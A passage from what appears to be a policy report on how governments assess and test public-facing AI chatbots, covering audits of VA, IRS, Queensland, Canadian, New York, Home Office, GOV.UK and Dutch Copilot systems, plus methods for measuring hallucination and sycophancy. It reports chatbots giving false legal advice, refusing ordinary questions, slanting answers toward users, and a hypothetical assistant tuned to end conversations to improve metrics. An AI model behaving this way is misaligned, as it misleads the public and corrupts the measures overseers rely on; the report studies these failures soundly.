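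The reviewers also checked how VA would learn of mistakes. Staff report medical errors and near misses through a general patient safety system, which had no way to mark an event as involving AI. VA also did not label notes that a chat tool had helped to write. If a false diagnosis was later found in a record, an investigator might not be able to tell whether a doctor or a chat tool had introduced it.

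VA could not calculate a rate either, because it had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools. The nearest indicator was an online discussion site about AI, which had 10,997 active users over 90 days. That shows a lot of interest, but VA still would not know whether ten reported false statements came from a thousand notes or a hundred thousand.

In January, before it had finished its interviews, VA OIG sent a preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to warn of a potential risk to patients. VA responded by improving contact between its AI teams and its patient safety centre, and began work on letting staff report AI-related events. This should help, although clinicians can report a false statement only if they notice it and know where it came from.

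During the review, neither tool had access to web search, so their knowledge was out of date. By the final report in June, VA had told the reviewers that Copilot Chat could now search the web. This might well correct some old answers about drug guidelines, but it could also introduce errors from unreliable pages. Any test results from the autumn would describe a different system from the one clinicians were using in the summer.

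The inspector general wants VA to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact AI and require safeguards, and the department's under secretary for health agreed. FedScoop highlights another finding, that VA's efforts to cut "unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" may have created new weaknesses. VA leaders can fairly reply that they were following instructions, because the White House memorandum that requires tests for high-impact AI also directs agencies to remove needless barriers to using it. An official who has to weigh those two demands has a reason to favor the search engine comparison.

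### An assistant older than the policy

QChat is a generative AI assistant that the Queensland government built for its employees. Since September 2024, the state's AI governance policy has required public bodies to assess the ethical risks of each AI system they use. A year later, the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) found that the Department of Transport and Main Roads had not done a dedicated ethical risk assessment for QChat, although it had identified some of the risks through its ordinary risk process.

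The auditors found the gap by comparing the department's actions with the policy. The gap is partly excusable because the department was using QChat before the policy existed. The state offers a standard questionnaire, the Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment, but its guidance did not make clear whether agencies should apply it to systems already in use, so those systems could go unassessed indefinitely. The auditors recommended that the government clarify this and how often agencies should repeat the assessment.

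The same department uses image recognition to detect drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. The department had not done a dedicated assessment for that system either, but the auditors were much less worried about it. People review the possible offences, and the department monitors the vendor. For QChat, the auditors found no governance arrangements specific to the system, no adequate monitoring of how staff used it, and no structured training.

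The camera system probably got more attention because its errors are easier to notice and check. A wrong fine angers the driver, and a reviewer can check the photograph for a phone. If QChat gives an employee a wrong summary of a regulation, the employee may never find out. Both systems lacked a form, so that can't explain the difference in their safeguards. What the department already understood about the possible errors seems a better explanation.

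A completed assessment might at least have prompted someone to consider the risk of hallucination. The Queensland Audit Office includes inaccurate or misleading content and overreliance on generated information in its examples of ethical risks from AI, but none of its seven recommendations calls for a test of QChat's accuracy. It asks the transport department to monitor use and train staff, and the central department to give agencies "content safety information". That phrase probably refers to records of harmful or inappropriate content. If so, the records would not show wrong answers that were polite and confident.

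The auditors said Queensland's central department had a limited view of AI use across the government, and the department agreed to improve it. As with the incomplete IRS inventory, nobody can follow up on an overdue assessment for a system they don't know about.

### Six questions for Charlie

The Auditor General of Canada, who reports to Parliament on how the government performs, tested the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, by asking it six tax questions. Charlie answered two correctly, while publicly available AI tools got five of the six right.

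At the time, Charlie followed rules that people had written, so its four wrong answers were not language model failures. If anything, the comparison favours language models, since the public tools were almost certainly built on them. The test method is still useful because it would work the same way on a system that writes its own sentences.

To test Charlie, the auditors needed only questions with known answers and the same access to the chatbot as any taxpayer. They did not need the source code, the vendor's help or a completed AIA. Charlie had no AIA, because Canada's directive does not apply to the tax agency.

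The auditors were right to ask the public tools the same questions. Had they tested only Charlie, the agency could have objected that the questions were obscure or the rules ambiguous. That objection is hard to sustain when free tools mostly answered the same questions correctly.

Six questions are far too few to estimate Charlie's overall accuracy, but a chatbot that answered 90% of such questions correctly would get two or fewer right in only about one in 800 six-question tests. So a test that takes an afternoon can reveal a bad chatbot, even if it can't distinguish a good one from a slightly better one. It also can't detect failures that the questions don't cover, such as sycophancy.

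The agency has since developed a generative successor to Charlie and, before releasing it, reported its accuracy as about 90%. The departments behind the four Canadian filings have published less about accuracy, even though they had to complete AIAs and the tax agency did not. A department can therefore measure accuracy without a form that asks for it, and completing the form does not ensure that it will.

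The new chatbot's 90% is not directly comparable with Charlie's two out of six, because different people chose the questions and marked the answers. Putting the auditors' six questions to the new chatbot would be a fairer comparison, provided nobody had adjusted it to answer those six. The 90% also means little until the agency explains what it counted as correct. An answer that gets the rule right but omits an exception could be marked correct or incorrect, as could one that sends the taxpayer to a phone line.

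Most importantly, the figure comes from before the chatbot's release. Test questions tend to be tidy, while real taxpayers leave out facts, ask two things at once and start from mistaken beliefs, so accuracy in use could easily be lower. It could also be higher if most people ask simple questions. To measure accuracy in use, staff would have to check the answers in a random sample of real conversations against tax law, and repeat this after each update. At 90% accuracy, a chatbot that handled 100,000 questions in a filing season would get 10,000 wrong, and the agency would want to know whether those were mostly about office addresses or about deductions.

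### When an agency cannot measure its own chatbot

TIGTA's earlier audit of IRS chatbots, published in June 2026, shows what can happen when nobody takes such samples. The IRS's data on chatbot performance are unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots work (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). The auditors told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat applications in its automated collection service (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

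An agency in this position might sincerely answer an impact assessment's question about accuracy, but it would have no sound basis for its answer. Suppose the benefits agency counts a conversation as a success if the claimant leaves without asking for a member of staff. The woman who is told she has 60 days to appeal thanks the assistant and closes the window, so she counts as a success. An official would report, citing this data, that the assistant performs well. A vendor who tuned the assistant to improve the same numbers would reward it for ending conversations, whether or not its answers were right.

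The auditors also reviewed 40 employees who answered live chats and found 60% of them handling several at once, according to The Trusted Professional's *IRS Chatbots Under Scrutiny After Audit Finds Accuracy and Oversight Concerns*. That could lower the quality of service, and it raises the risk of sending one taxpayer's details to another. Agencies often list referral to a human as a safeguard on their forms, but it is a weaker safeguard when that person is handling several chats at once.

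This audit, like the one of Charlie, applies whether a chatbot selects prepared answers or writes new ones. An agency could in principle have an expert read and correct all the prepared answers once, but a language model has no fixed set of answers to review, so sampling its real output is almost the only way to check it.

### What the people who complete the forms report

Audits describe what agencies failed to do, and usually say little about why. Studies of the people who complete assessments help a bit here.

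*FRAIA in action* (2024), a report by Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde on a pilot of the Dutch fundamental rights assessment, notes that some organisations were eager to take part but had trouble finding a suitable case. They could not always tell whether a technology involved an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. The pilot team proposed a quick scan that organisations could use before deciding whether to do the full assessment.

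These were willing participants with access to experts. A busy office that buys a "smart search" feature as part of a larger software package is less likely to recognise that it now runs a language model. Some missing assessments do reflect a lack of diligence, as compliance audits tend to assume, but the Dutch experience suggests that in other cases nobody realised an assessment was due. More pressure to comply would not help in those cases, but a quick scan might if it included a question an ordinary official can answer, such as whether the product produces sentences that nobody at the agency has read.

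People who do complete assessments seem to want more from them than compliance. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) describes the development of a standard report with its future users. Participants imagined using the template to guide the design of an AI application as well as to demonstrate compliance before launch. This is encouraging, since a team that thinks about wrong deadlines while it is still choosing the documents can do more about them than one that waits until the day before launch. But participants were describing what they expected to do, and a team with a launch date may behave differently from people who have just been thinking about good design in a study.

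Help from specialists may matter more than the template. Deshaies, the Canadian official who spoke to the World Privacy Forum, said his team's advice made AIAs more robust. He is well placed to know, but he has an obvious interest in crediting his own team. Departments that ask for help also probably take the assessment seriously already, so their forms might have been better anyway. The same caution applies to pilots that rely on volunteers, such as the Dutch one and Australia's, which included 21 agencies.

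### Does completing a form change the project?

The evidence so far leans towards sceptics of impact assessments, with some important qualifications. Sceptics think the team has already decided what to build and the form records that decision in respectable language. Supporters hope the questions make the team notice a problem and fix it.

An assessment cannot shape a design that staff have already settled. Yet the IRS is finishing assessments for systems already in use, and Queensland's auditors want agencies to know when to assess tools retrospectively. The Canadian pay assistant's raw score and tier did not change when it moved from artificial records to real cases. If so large a change barely registers on the form, the form is probably not shaping the project.

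The IRS interviews don't fit either view well. Staff checked their data, but the assessment didn't prompt them to document the checks, so the form appears neither to have driven the work nor to have recorded it. Similarly, the Queensland department had put human review in place for its cameras without a dedicated assessment. Good practice in both cases seems to have come from professional habit, so when a well-documented system has good safeguards, the form is not necessarily the reason.

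However, some people say that assessments help or would help, and their testimony deserves some weight. The Dutch pilot also provides a modest example of how an organisation can learn from an assessment form. If it tries to start an assessment and discovers that it can't say whether its software contains an algorithm, it has learned something it needed to know, though not whether the software works.

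A late assessment may also be more useful for a language model than for other technology. An environmental statement can do little to change a road's route after the road is built, but the benefits agency can rewrite its assistant's instructions and remove a bad document within a day. If the agency's form required it to ask the assistant 100 questions, completing the form six months after launch could still lead to a better assistant by the end of the week. Lateness is still a serious fault, because claimants have been getting wrong answers in the meantime.

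The clearest changes in this evidence followed audits. VA began work on letting staff report AI-related events after its inspector general's warning. The IRS says it has already adopted the recommendations on data quality, and the Queensland departments accepted every recommendation addressed to them. These responses don't prove that the systems were repaired, and agencies have good reasons to sound cooperative. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if Metcalf and colleagues are right about outside forums.

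Better evidence would not be hard to collect. An agency with 40 AI tools to assess could randomly choose 20 whose teams would complete the form at the start of design, while the other teams completed it just before launch. An evaluator who didn't know which group each team was in could then count the tests each team ran and the changes it made, and put the same questions to every finished system. If the early group's tools gave fewer wrong answers, the improvement could be attributed to completing the form early. Canada could make a rougher comparison using the assessments it has already published. The World Privacy Forum notes that a 2023 update to the AIA required departments to evaluate a system's effects on particular groups of people. Comparing projects before and after the update might show whether the new questions led departments to run tests, although a department that had become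 more careful for other reasons would show the same change.

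## What tests and failures of deployed systems revealed

In March 2024, reporters asked New York City's business chatbot a few questions about city law and found that it was telling employers they could take their workers' tips. The city's public filing on the chatbot, from the same month, listed the language model and both vendors but included no information about errors, because the form had no question about them. In Britain, officials found faults in two government systems by testing them before wide release. Dutch assessors studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, and rated its false statements about people a high risk. Of these four investigations, only the Dutch one was an impact assessment.

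### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot opened in September 2023 to help business owners with permits, licences and rules. The city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 official web pages. About six months later, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY asked it questions. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot said that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in the city, and the third is illegal except in rare cases. An official page is very unlikely to have said that these practices were legal, so the answers were probably hallucinations whether they are checked against the law or the city's own documents.

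Offenhartz (2024) reported days later in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had kept the chatbot online. Officials added a more prominent warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether people could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning had not changed the chatbot's answers. It also left business owners to check those answers, though many were presumably asking because they didn't know the rule.

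New York's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. The report is a transparency record, like the British one, not an impact assessment. The chatbot's entry in New York City's *2023 Algorithmic Tools Reporting* (2024) identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is more than the Canadian departments disclosed about their four tools. But none of the form's nine elements concerns accuracy, errors or testing, so an official could have completed every field without mentioning any wrong answers.

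The form later gained more elements, but none covers accuracy. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) has 14 elements, and its entry for the chatbot lists security updates and a newer model but omits the false answers that the press had reported a year earlier. The 2026 report has 18 elements. A new one on autonomy helps a little, because the office described the chatbot as "fully autonomous", and a reader could infer that no employee checked its answers before the public saw them.

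New York does better than Canada on scope. The 2026 edition's guidance lists a public chatbot as an example of a tool that agencies must report, because the city treats giving information to the public as a material impact. The MyCity chatbot was therefore in scope, but the process did not meet the next condition because it included no question about the failure.

Nobody outside the Office of Technology and Innovation seems to have checked the entry either. The office built the chatbot and also runs the reporting process, so any check it made would have been of its own submission. According to a summary of an October 2024 council hearing, citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), the office has no mechanism to independently verify all agencies' submissions.

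The press reports eventually contributed to the chatbot's closure. A member of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team saw them and flagged the chatbot as a possible way to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports.

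### Two accuracy figures for one chatbot

The city measured the chatbot's accuracy, but auditors calculated lower rates than it reported. In its response to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), the technology office said the chatbot was consistently more than 95% accurate and had almost no hallucinations. The auditors recalculated the rates for August 2025 and got 84.8% to 92.7%.

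The rates differed because the office divided by the number of prompts "recorded", while the auditors divided by the number of questions users asked. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the system records 900 of them with a response, and staff judge 860 of those responses accurate. The chatbot would be 96% accurate by the office's method and 86% by the auditors'. When calculating its rate, the office also left out responses it had classed as having "room for improvement".

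User ratings show the same problem. In July and August 2025, users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative feedback, while the office reported it as around 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating and misled users less likely.

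Adding a question about accuracy to New York's form might have made things worse, because the office would probably have written "over 95%" and given readers less reason to worry than they had with no figure. To judge that figure, readers would also have needed to know how many questions users asked, how many got no answer, and how staff graded the answers to the rest.

By 2025 the chatbot's faults had changed. In a sample of 48 questions that it should have answered, it did not answer 23. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, they received an apology that the chatbot only had information about city government. They repeated the question and received a detailed answer. The chatbot failed to answer another question when it ended in "kid 5 year old" but answered it when it ended in "5 year old kid". The auditors noted that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities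 or limited English. Refusing to answer is less dangerous than wrongly telling employers they can take workers' tips, but a rate that excludes unanswered questions will not show these refusals.

The office says it tested the chatbot in 2023, before or around its launch. The auditors received a one-page summary and could not tell from it whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. They recommended structured tests designed to expose faults. The office disagreed, saying it already did such testing.

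### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's immigration ministry, tested a language model that summarises asylum interviews. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and officials hoped the summaries would save decision-makers time. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases between May and October 2024. The ministry gave the tool to 60 decision-makers in the first phase and 45 in the second, and a comparison group of 15 worked without it in each phase.

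Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker could use it, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office does not give the total number of summaries. Decision-makers with the tool logged 334 cases, and if these were all the summaries that passed the check, the specialists removed about 33. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 12%.

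The Home Office also does not separate inaccurate summaries from incomplete ones. If an applicant said he fled in 2021 and the summary says 2019, the summary contains a hallucination. A summary that leaves out his account of being tortured may contain no false statement, though the omission could harm him far more. The share of summaries with a hallucination could therefore be anything up to 9%, or slightly more if the specialists missed some.

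The evaluators compared a sample of decisions from both groups and concluded that the tool neither improved nor worsened the quality of the decisions. But decision-makers saw only the summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the result might not hold if the Home Office used the tool without that check.

Keeping the check would take a lot of specialists' time. The tool saved 23 minutes per case, or 32%, so reviewing a transcript without it took about 72 minutes. A specialist has to know what the transcript contains to notice that a summary has left something out. If that takes close to 72 minutes, checking every summary would take about three times as long as the tool saves. Checking a random sample would take less time and would measure the error rate, but most of the faulty summaries would still reach decision-makers.

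In April 2026, an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister responsible, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum* that the tool followed the "human in the loop" principle and that staff could not use it to decide a claim. A person therefore makes the decision, but may still rely on a faulty summary. In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Only 26 users answered a survey, and 23% of them (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

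The Home Office tested a second tool, which searches and summarises policy information about applicants' countries. Users said it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. The evaluation includes no specialist check of those answers, so it does not measure how often they were wrong.

Officials had completed equality impact assessments for both tools. These are meant to consider effects on different groups, and the Home Office says they show that it complies with its legal duty. Yet its evaluators acknowledged that the summary tool's pilot was too small to test fully for differences across all characteristics. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, makes the related criticism that the 9% figure does not show how errors were distributed by nationality or language. If interpreters' English leads to more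 errors for speakers of some languages, an equality assessment should cover that, but this pilot could not have provided the data.

### GOV.UK Chat before its launch

GOV.UK Chat is the closest real counterpart to the invented benefits assistant. It uses official guidance to answer the public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other services. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and first invited 1,000 users to try it. About 70% found the responses useful and 65% were satisfied, according to Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues*. But GDS wrote in its January 2024 findings, quoted by the public sector magazine GPSJ, that some answers fell short of the accuracy the site needed and that there were "a few cases of hallucination", mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

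The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) might have released its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, two years earlier if it had relied on user satisfaction. Instead, it ran two larger public pilots, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%. GDS counted partly correct answers as inaccurate.

That rule makes the figure stricter than New York's. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a reported answer that left out a threshold and did not ask the user for the facts needed to apply it. GDS's method would count such an answer as an error even if everything in it were true. New York might have put it under "room for improvement" and left it out of the calculation. So GOV.UK Chat's 90% may well represent better performance than the MyCity chatbot's 95%.

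Testing only for hallucination can miss misleading omissions. Suppose the benefits assistant tells a claimant that savings reduce her payment but doesn't mention that the rule applies only above a certain amount. If her savings are below that amount, she may decide not to claim. A tester who checked each sentence against the guidance would find no error.

Trendall (2026) reports in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the version in the first trial used the technology behind ChatGPT, while the version in the GOV.UK app uses Anthropic's Claude. The first trial's results are therefore of little use for judging the current chatbot. The improvement from 76% to 90% is more informative, but part of it could come from easier questions if GDS did not put the same questions to both versions.

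In May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) added GOV.UK Chat as an optional feature to the app, which then had 563,000 registered users. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) describes checks with the UK's AI Security Institute before release and continued monitoring afterwards. An internal assessment may have prompted some of this work, but only people grading answers could have produced the error rate.

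### Testing models on the same kind of question

Researchers at the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from public information on GOV.UK for *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026). They put the questions to 11 language models and measured the factual accuracy and length of the responses, and how often the models declined to answer.

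The Open Data Institute judged that several models, including small and open ones, could do the job reasonably well. But every model's accuracy varied widely from answer to answer, with a "long tail" of unreliable responses. The models also rarely declined to answer, so they would often have given users a poor answer instead of none. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation that most tests reward guessing.

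An average score can hide a few severe failures. An assistant that leaves a minor detail out of every answer could score about the same as one that gives 95 perfect answers and five disastrous ones, but a benefits agency would much rather have the first.

The researchers tested models, not a government service. GOV.UK Chat works from official pages, which should prevent many of the errors a model makes from memory. The questions are also synthetic and probably tidier than real ones. The results can help an agency choose a model but cannot replace a test of the finished assistant. But an agency could put the relevant questions to its own assistant, after checking that the set's answers still match current guidance.

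The Open Data Institute reported that when researchers gave models examples to follow, the models' answers became shorter and less accurate, drawing on information that GOV.UK did not support. An official who adds three model answers to the benefits assistant's instructions to make it more concise might lower its accuracy in the same way. Few officials would see that edit as a system change that calls for a new assessment.

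### The Dutch assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The Dutch case is the best evidence that an impact assessment can catch a failure. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, carried out a data protection impact assessment with the consultancy Privacy Company to find out whether its members could safely use Microsoft 365 Copilot. A Dutch justice ministry unit that negotiates with software suppliers for central government also took part. In December 2024 SURF advised schools not to use the product for the time being, according to the VO Council's *SURF raadt gebruik van Microsoft 365 Copilot vooralsnog af vanwege privacyrisico’s* (2024).

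The assessors examined Copilot itself and what happened to users' data, rather than relying on Microsoft's description, which SURF called "incomplete and incomprehensible" about data collection. They identified four high risks. One was that Copilot could give inaccurate or incomplete personal data when asked about, for example, a professor or a politician. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reports that SURF also worried that users would trust such answers too much.

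This is hallucination, though the assessors treated it as a data protection problem. European law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, so an invented statement about a professor may breach it. Copilot is a general office tool that makes no decisions about anyone, so Canada's directive might not have required an assessment of it. The Dutch assessment covered Copilot because it processes personal data.

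Microsoft responded by changing the product and negotiating. According to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, a 217-page update found that Microsoft had reduced all four high risks. An 18-month retention period for some data and inaccurate personal data in Copilot's replies remained medium risks. Microsoft (2025) announced in September that SURF and the ministry now advised responsible adoption. Writing for the company in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, Kimmijser (2026) reported that a reassessment in May 2026 left that advice unchanged.

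The remaining medium risk is harder to remove because no setting stops a language model from making false statements, whereas Microsoft could shorten a retention period by changing one. SURF therefore gave its members continuing duties. According to Privacy Company, these include writing clear policies on generative AI, blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, seriously monitoring the quality of work produced with Copilot, and sending SURF copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data. Collecting complaints from the whole sector could reveal a pattern that no single university would see. But somebody has to notice a false statement before they can complain about it, and the professor whom Copilot describes wrongly may never see the answer.

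This success has limits. A medium rating is a judgement about likelihood and severity, so a university can't learn from it how many answers in a hundred are wrong. The legal basis also covers only statements about people, so a data protection assessor could reasonably ignore a wrong appeal deadline given by the benefits assistant. Finally, a central assessment cannot cover what each institution adds. According to de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, it is meant to help organisations do their own assessments.

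A government also probably couldn't repeat an exercise of this size for every tool. SURF could justify it because many institutions wanted the same product. The institutions also had leverage as a group, since Microsoft stood to lose an entire sector's business. A single agency that found the same fault probably couldn't get Microsoft to fix it.

### Could a better-completed form have revealed the failures?

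The table covers the four deployed or piloted systems. "Better-completed" means that officials answer the existing questions fully and honestly, without any new questions.

| System | What went wrong | Who found it, and how | When | Could a better-completed form have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | False legal advice; later, refusals and inconsistent answers | Reporters and then auditors, by asking it questions | About six months after launch | No: the form had no question about errors |
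| Asylum summaries | Inaccurate or incomplete summaries | Specialists, by checking every summary | During the pilot, before decision-makers used the summaries | Unlikely: equality assessments concern differences between groups |
| GOV.UK Chat | Hallucinations and partial answers | Its developers, by grading answers | In trials before the launch in the app | Only by reporting the results of the trials |
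| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Inaccurate personal data | SURF and its consultants, by examining the product | Before SURF accepted its use | Yes: the assessment itself identified the risk |

A more diligent official would have made little difference in New York. The person who completed the chatbot's entry could have added a warning to the general description, but was not prompted to and may not have known about the errors. In the two British cases, officials already knew the systems made mistakes because they had paid people to check. A form could have made those checks public or compulsory, but could not have replaced them.

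Unlike the other assessments, the Dutch one was done by people with no stake in launching the product, and their employer, SURF, could advise thousands of potential users not to use it. This is close to what Metcalf and colleagues call a forum, although SURF is a buyers' cooperative with no regulatory powers.

### Sycophancy, wrong goals and drift

None of these cases is a confirmed example of sycophancy. Many of the MyCity chatbot's early errors were permissive, such as telling users that they could take workers' tips, refuse cash and rely on it for professional advice, which could suggest sycophancy. But when a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, the chatbot firmly said no, and the reporters presented that answer as wrong too. A model that simply gave users the answers they wanted would have said yes. Determining whether the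 chatbot was sycophantic would have required repeating a legal question while changing only the user's stated opinion.

The asylum search tool has a chat interface, so a decision-maker's expectations could slant its summaries, as with the benefits agency's staff tool. The Home Office requires staff to open the full policy document, which should help, but its evaluation describes no test for slanted summaries.

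Goal misgeneralization is even harder to identify from outside. The MyCity chatbot refused to discuss trash collection on the grounds that it covered only city government topics, applying a sensible restriction to the wrong question. A crude filter or a failed search seems a likelier cause than a goal learned in training, because the chatbot answered the same question moments later and a learned goal would probably produce more consistent behaviour.

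The performance of New York City's chatbot could have drifted in 2024, because the city changed the system repeatedly. The city's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists several rounds of prompt changes in April, a move to GPT-4 Turbo in May and another to GPT-4o in June. The main public filing for that year mentions only GPT-4o. The city says that each change improved the responses but gives no figures from before and after. It introduced its custom metrics in August, so it may not have had a consistent measure during the months when the system changed most.

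The reporters may have seen the chatbot drift. They asked it the lawyer's question about rent twice, word for word, and got answers drastically different from the one he had received. They suspected that the city was changing the system, and it may have been. But the answers could also have varied by chance, since the auditors still got different answers to identical questions more than a year later. The city could have distinguished drift from chance by repeating a fixed set of questions every month.

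### Which failures become known

These cases are a poor guide to how often each failure occurs, because some failures are much easier to discover than others. Anyone with a web browser could use the MyCity chatbot, and it answered questions about city law, many of which have a yes or no answer that a reporter can look up. Its errors also made good news stories, since a chatbot that told employers to break the law was more likely to attract attention than one that gave slightly incomplete advice about licence renewals.

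Asylum summaries have none of these features. Applicants are not told when officials use the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, so they cannot compare the summary with what they said. The public knows about the 9% only because the Home Office had specialists check the summaries. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the campaign group Foxglove obtained official documents under freedom of information law and passed them to a newspaper.

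Even people who can see the answers may not recognise the errors. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users in tests believed the chatbot's answers could not be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, while others thought they would spot any inaccuracies. GDS therefore began to explain hallucination to new users. Because users can miss errors, complaints are a weak signal of them. New York's small business department received only 16 questions or complaints about the whole MyCity business site in 2024, the year reporters showed that its chatbot was giving illegal advice.

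Sycophancy is probably the least likely of the four to produce a complaint, because the user hears what he hoped to hear. The claimant with the confident sister leaves happy, and if the agency later reduces his payment, he may blame the rule or his sister. Good performance figures can conceal goal misgeneralization, and a first-time user can't tell that answers have changed because he has no earlier ones to compare. This would explain why nearly all the known cases are hallucinations, even if the other failures are common.

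The bias also makes agencies that publish error rates look worse than agencies that don't. GDS graded its chatbot's answers strictly and published the result, so critics can say that one answer in ten falls short. Canada's pay assistant has no published error rate, but that is no reason to think it makes fewer mistakes.

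## How researchers measure hallucination and sycophancy

Researchers measure hallucination by asking a system questions whose answers they already know and counting the false replies. They measure sycophancy by asking each question at least twice, once neutrally and once with a user's opinion attached, and counting how many correct answers become wrong when the opinion is included. An agency can do both with a few hundred questions and some staff time. But testers have to decide what to ask, what counts as an error and who marks the answers, and each decision can greatly change the final percentage.

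### From a question to an error rate

A test of a deployed system should start with real questions. The benefits agency could draw 300 at random from its phone and email records and remove the names, without correcting spelling mistakes or filling in missing facts. Public tests are often designed with other aims. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests from Google that includes 2,104 questions for models to answer without looking anything up. The researchers began with questions that many people ask, then kept only those that five openly available models all got wrong. The best model answered 76% correctly, but because the questions were selected this way, that score doesn't show how often it gets ordinary questions wrong.

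Some test questions should ask about things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about made-up concepts. Its six main models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what the concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So a claimant who asks how to apply for a nonexistent winter boots allowance is probably more likely to get a false answer than one who asks whether there is such an allowance. Officials who write test questions only from the list of real benefits would miss both cases.

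Testers should settle the right answers before they see the system's replies. For the FACTS memory questions, three people independently checked each answer and looked for a Wikipedia page that supported it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the questions in its factual test are still faulty after careful checking, for reasons such as ambiguous wording and websites that disagree. A test with that many faults cannot reliably separate a system that is right 98% of the time from one that is right 99%.

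The benefits agency can take its reference answers from law and guidance, which should cause fewer disputes, but those answers change. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose facts that stay the same. Such tests leave out facts like an appeal deadline, which a legislature can cut from 60 days to 30, so the agency would have to date each reference answer and check it again before reusing it.

For an assistant that answers from documents, the tester also records the passage that contains the answer and compares each claim in the reply with that passage. Suppose the assistant writes that a claimant has 30 days to appeal, that she can appeal online, and that most appeals succeed. The guidance gives 30 days, requires appeals by post and doesn't mention success rates. The tester marks the first claim as supported, the second as contradicted and the third as unsupported.

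If two of the three claims in an answer are faulty, a report could count two faulty claims or one faulty answer. The FACTS document test uses the stricter unit, failing the whole answer if a single claim lacks support. It also fails answers that are accurate but too vague to help. For example, if someone asks why revenue fell, an answer that the company "faced challenges" would fail.

A reply can pass these checks and still leave out the savings threshold that determines whether someone should claim. For questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts in advance, and a response had to include those facts and avoid contradictions. The same method would work for benefits advice if the agency listed the threshold as essential.

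### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Testers should count replies that express doubt separately from right and wrong answers. Suppose two assistants each receive 100 questions and answer 70 correctly. The first refers the remaining 30 to staff, while the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second scores higher on accuracy, 76% to 70%, even though it gave 24 wrong answers and the first gave none.

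| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Referred | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70 |
| Guessing | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% | 52 |

An agency that compared only accuracy would choose the guessing assistant, and 24 people would get wrong advice. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers who compare models by accuracy have the same incentive to favor guessing.

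*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring models only on accuracy can favor a model that makes more errors. It compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy had been lower in the first test because it declined questions when unsure.

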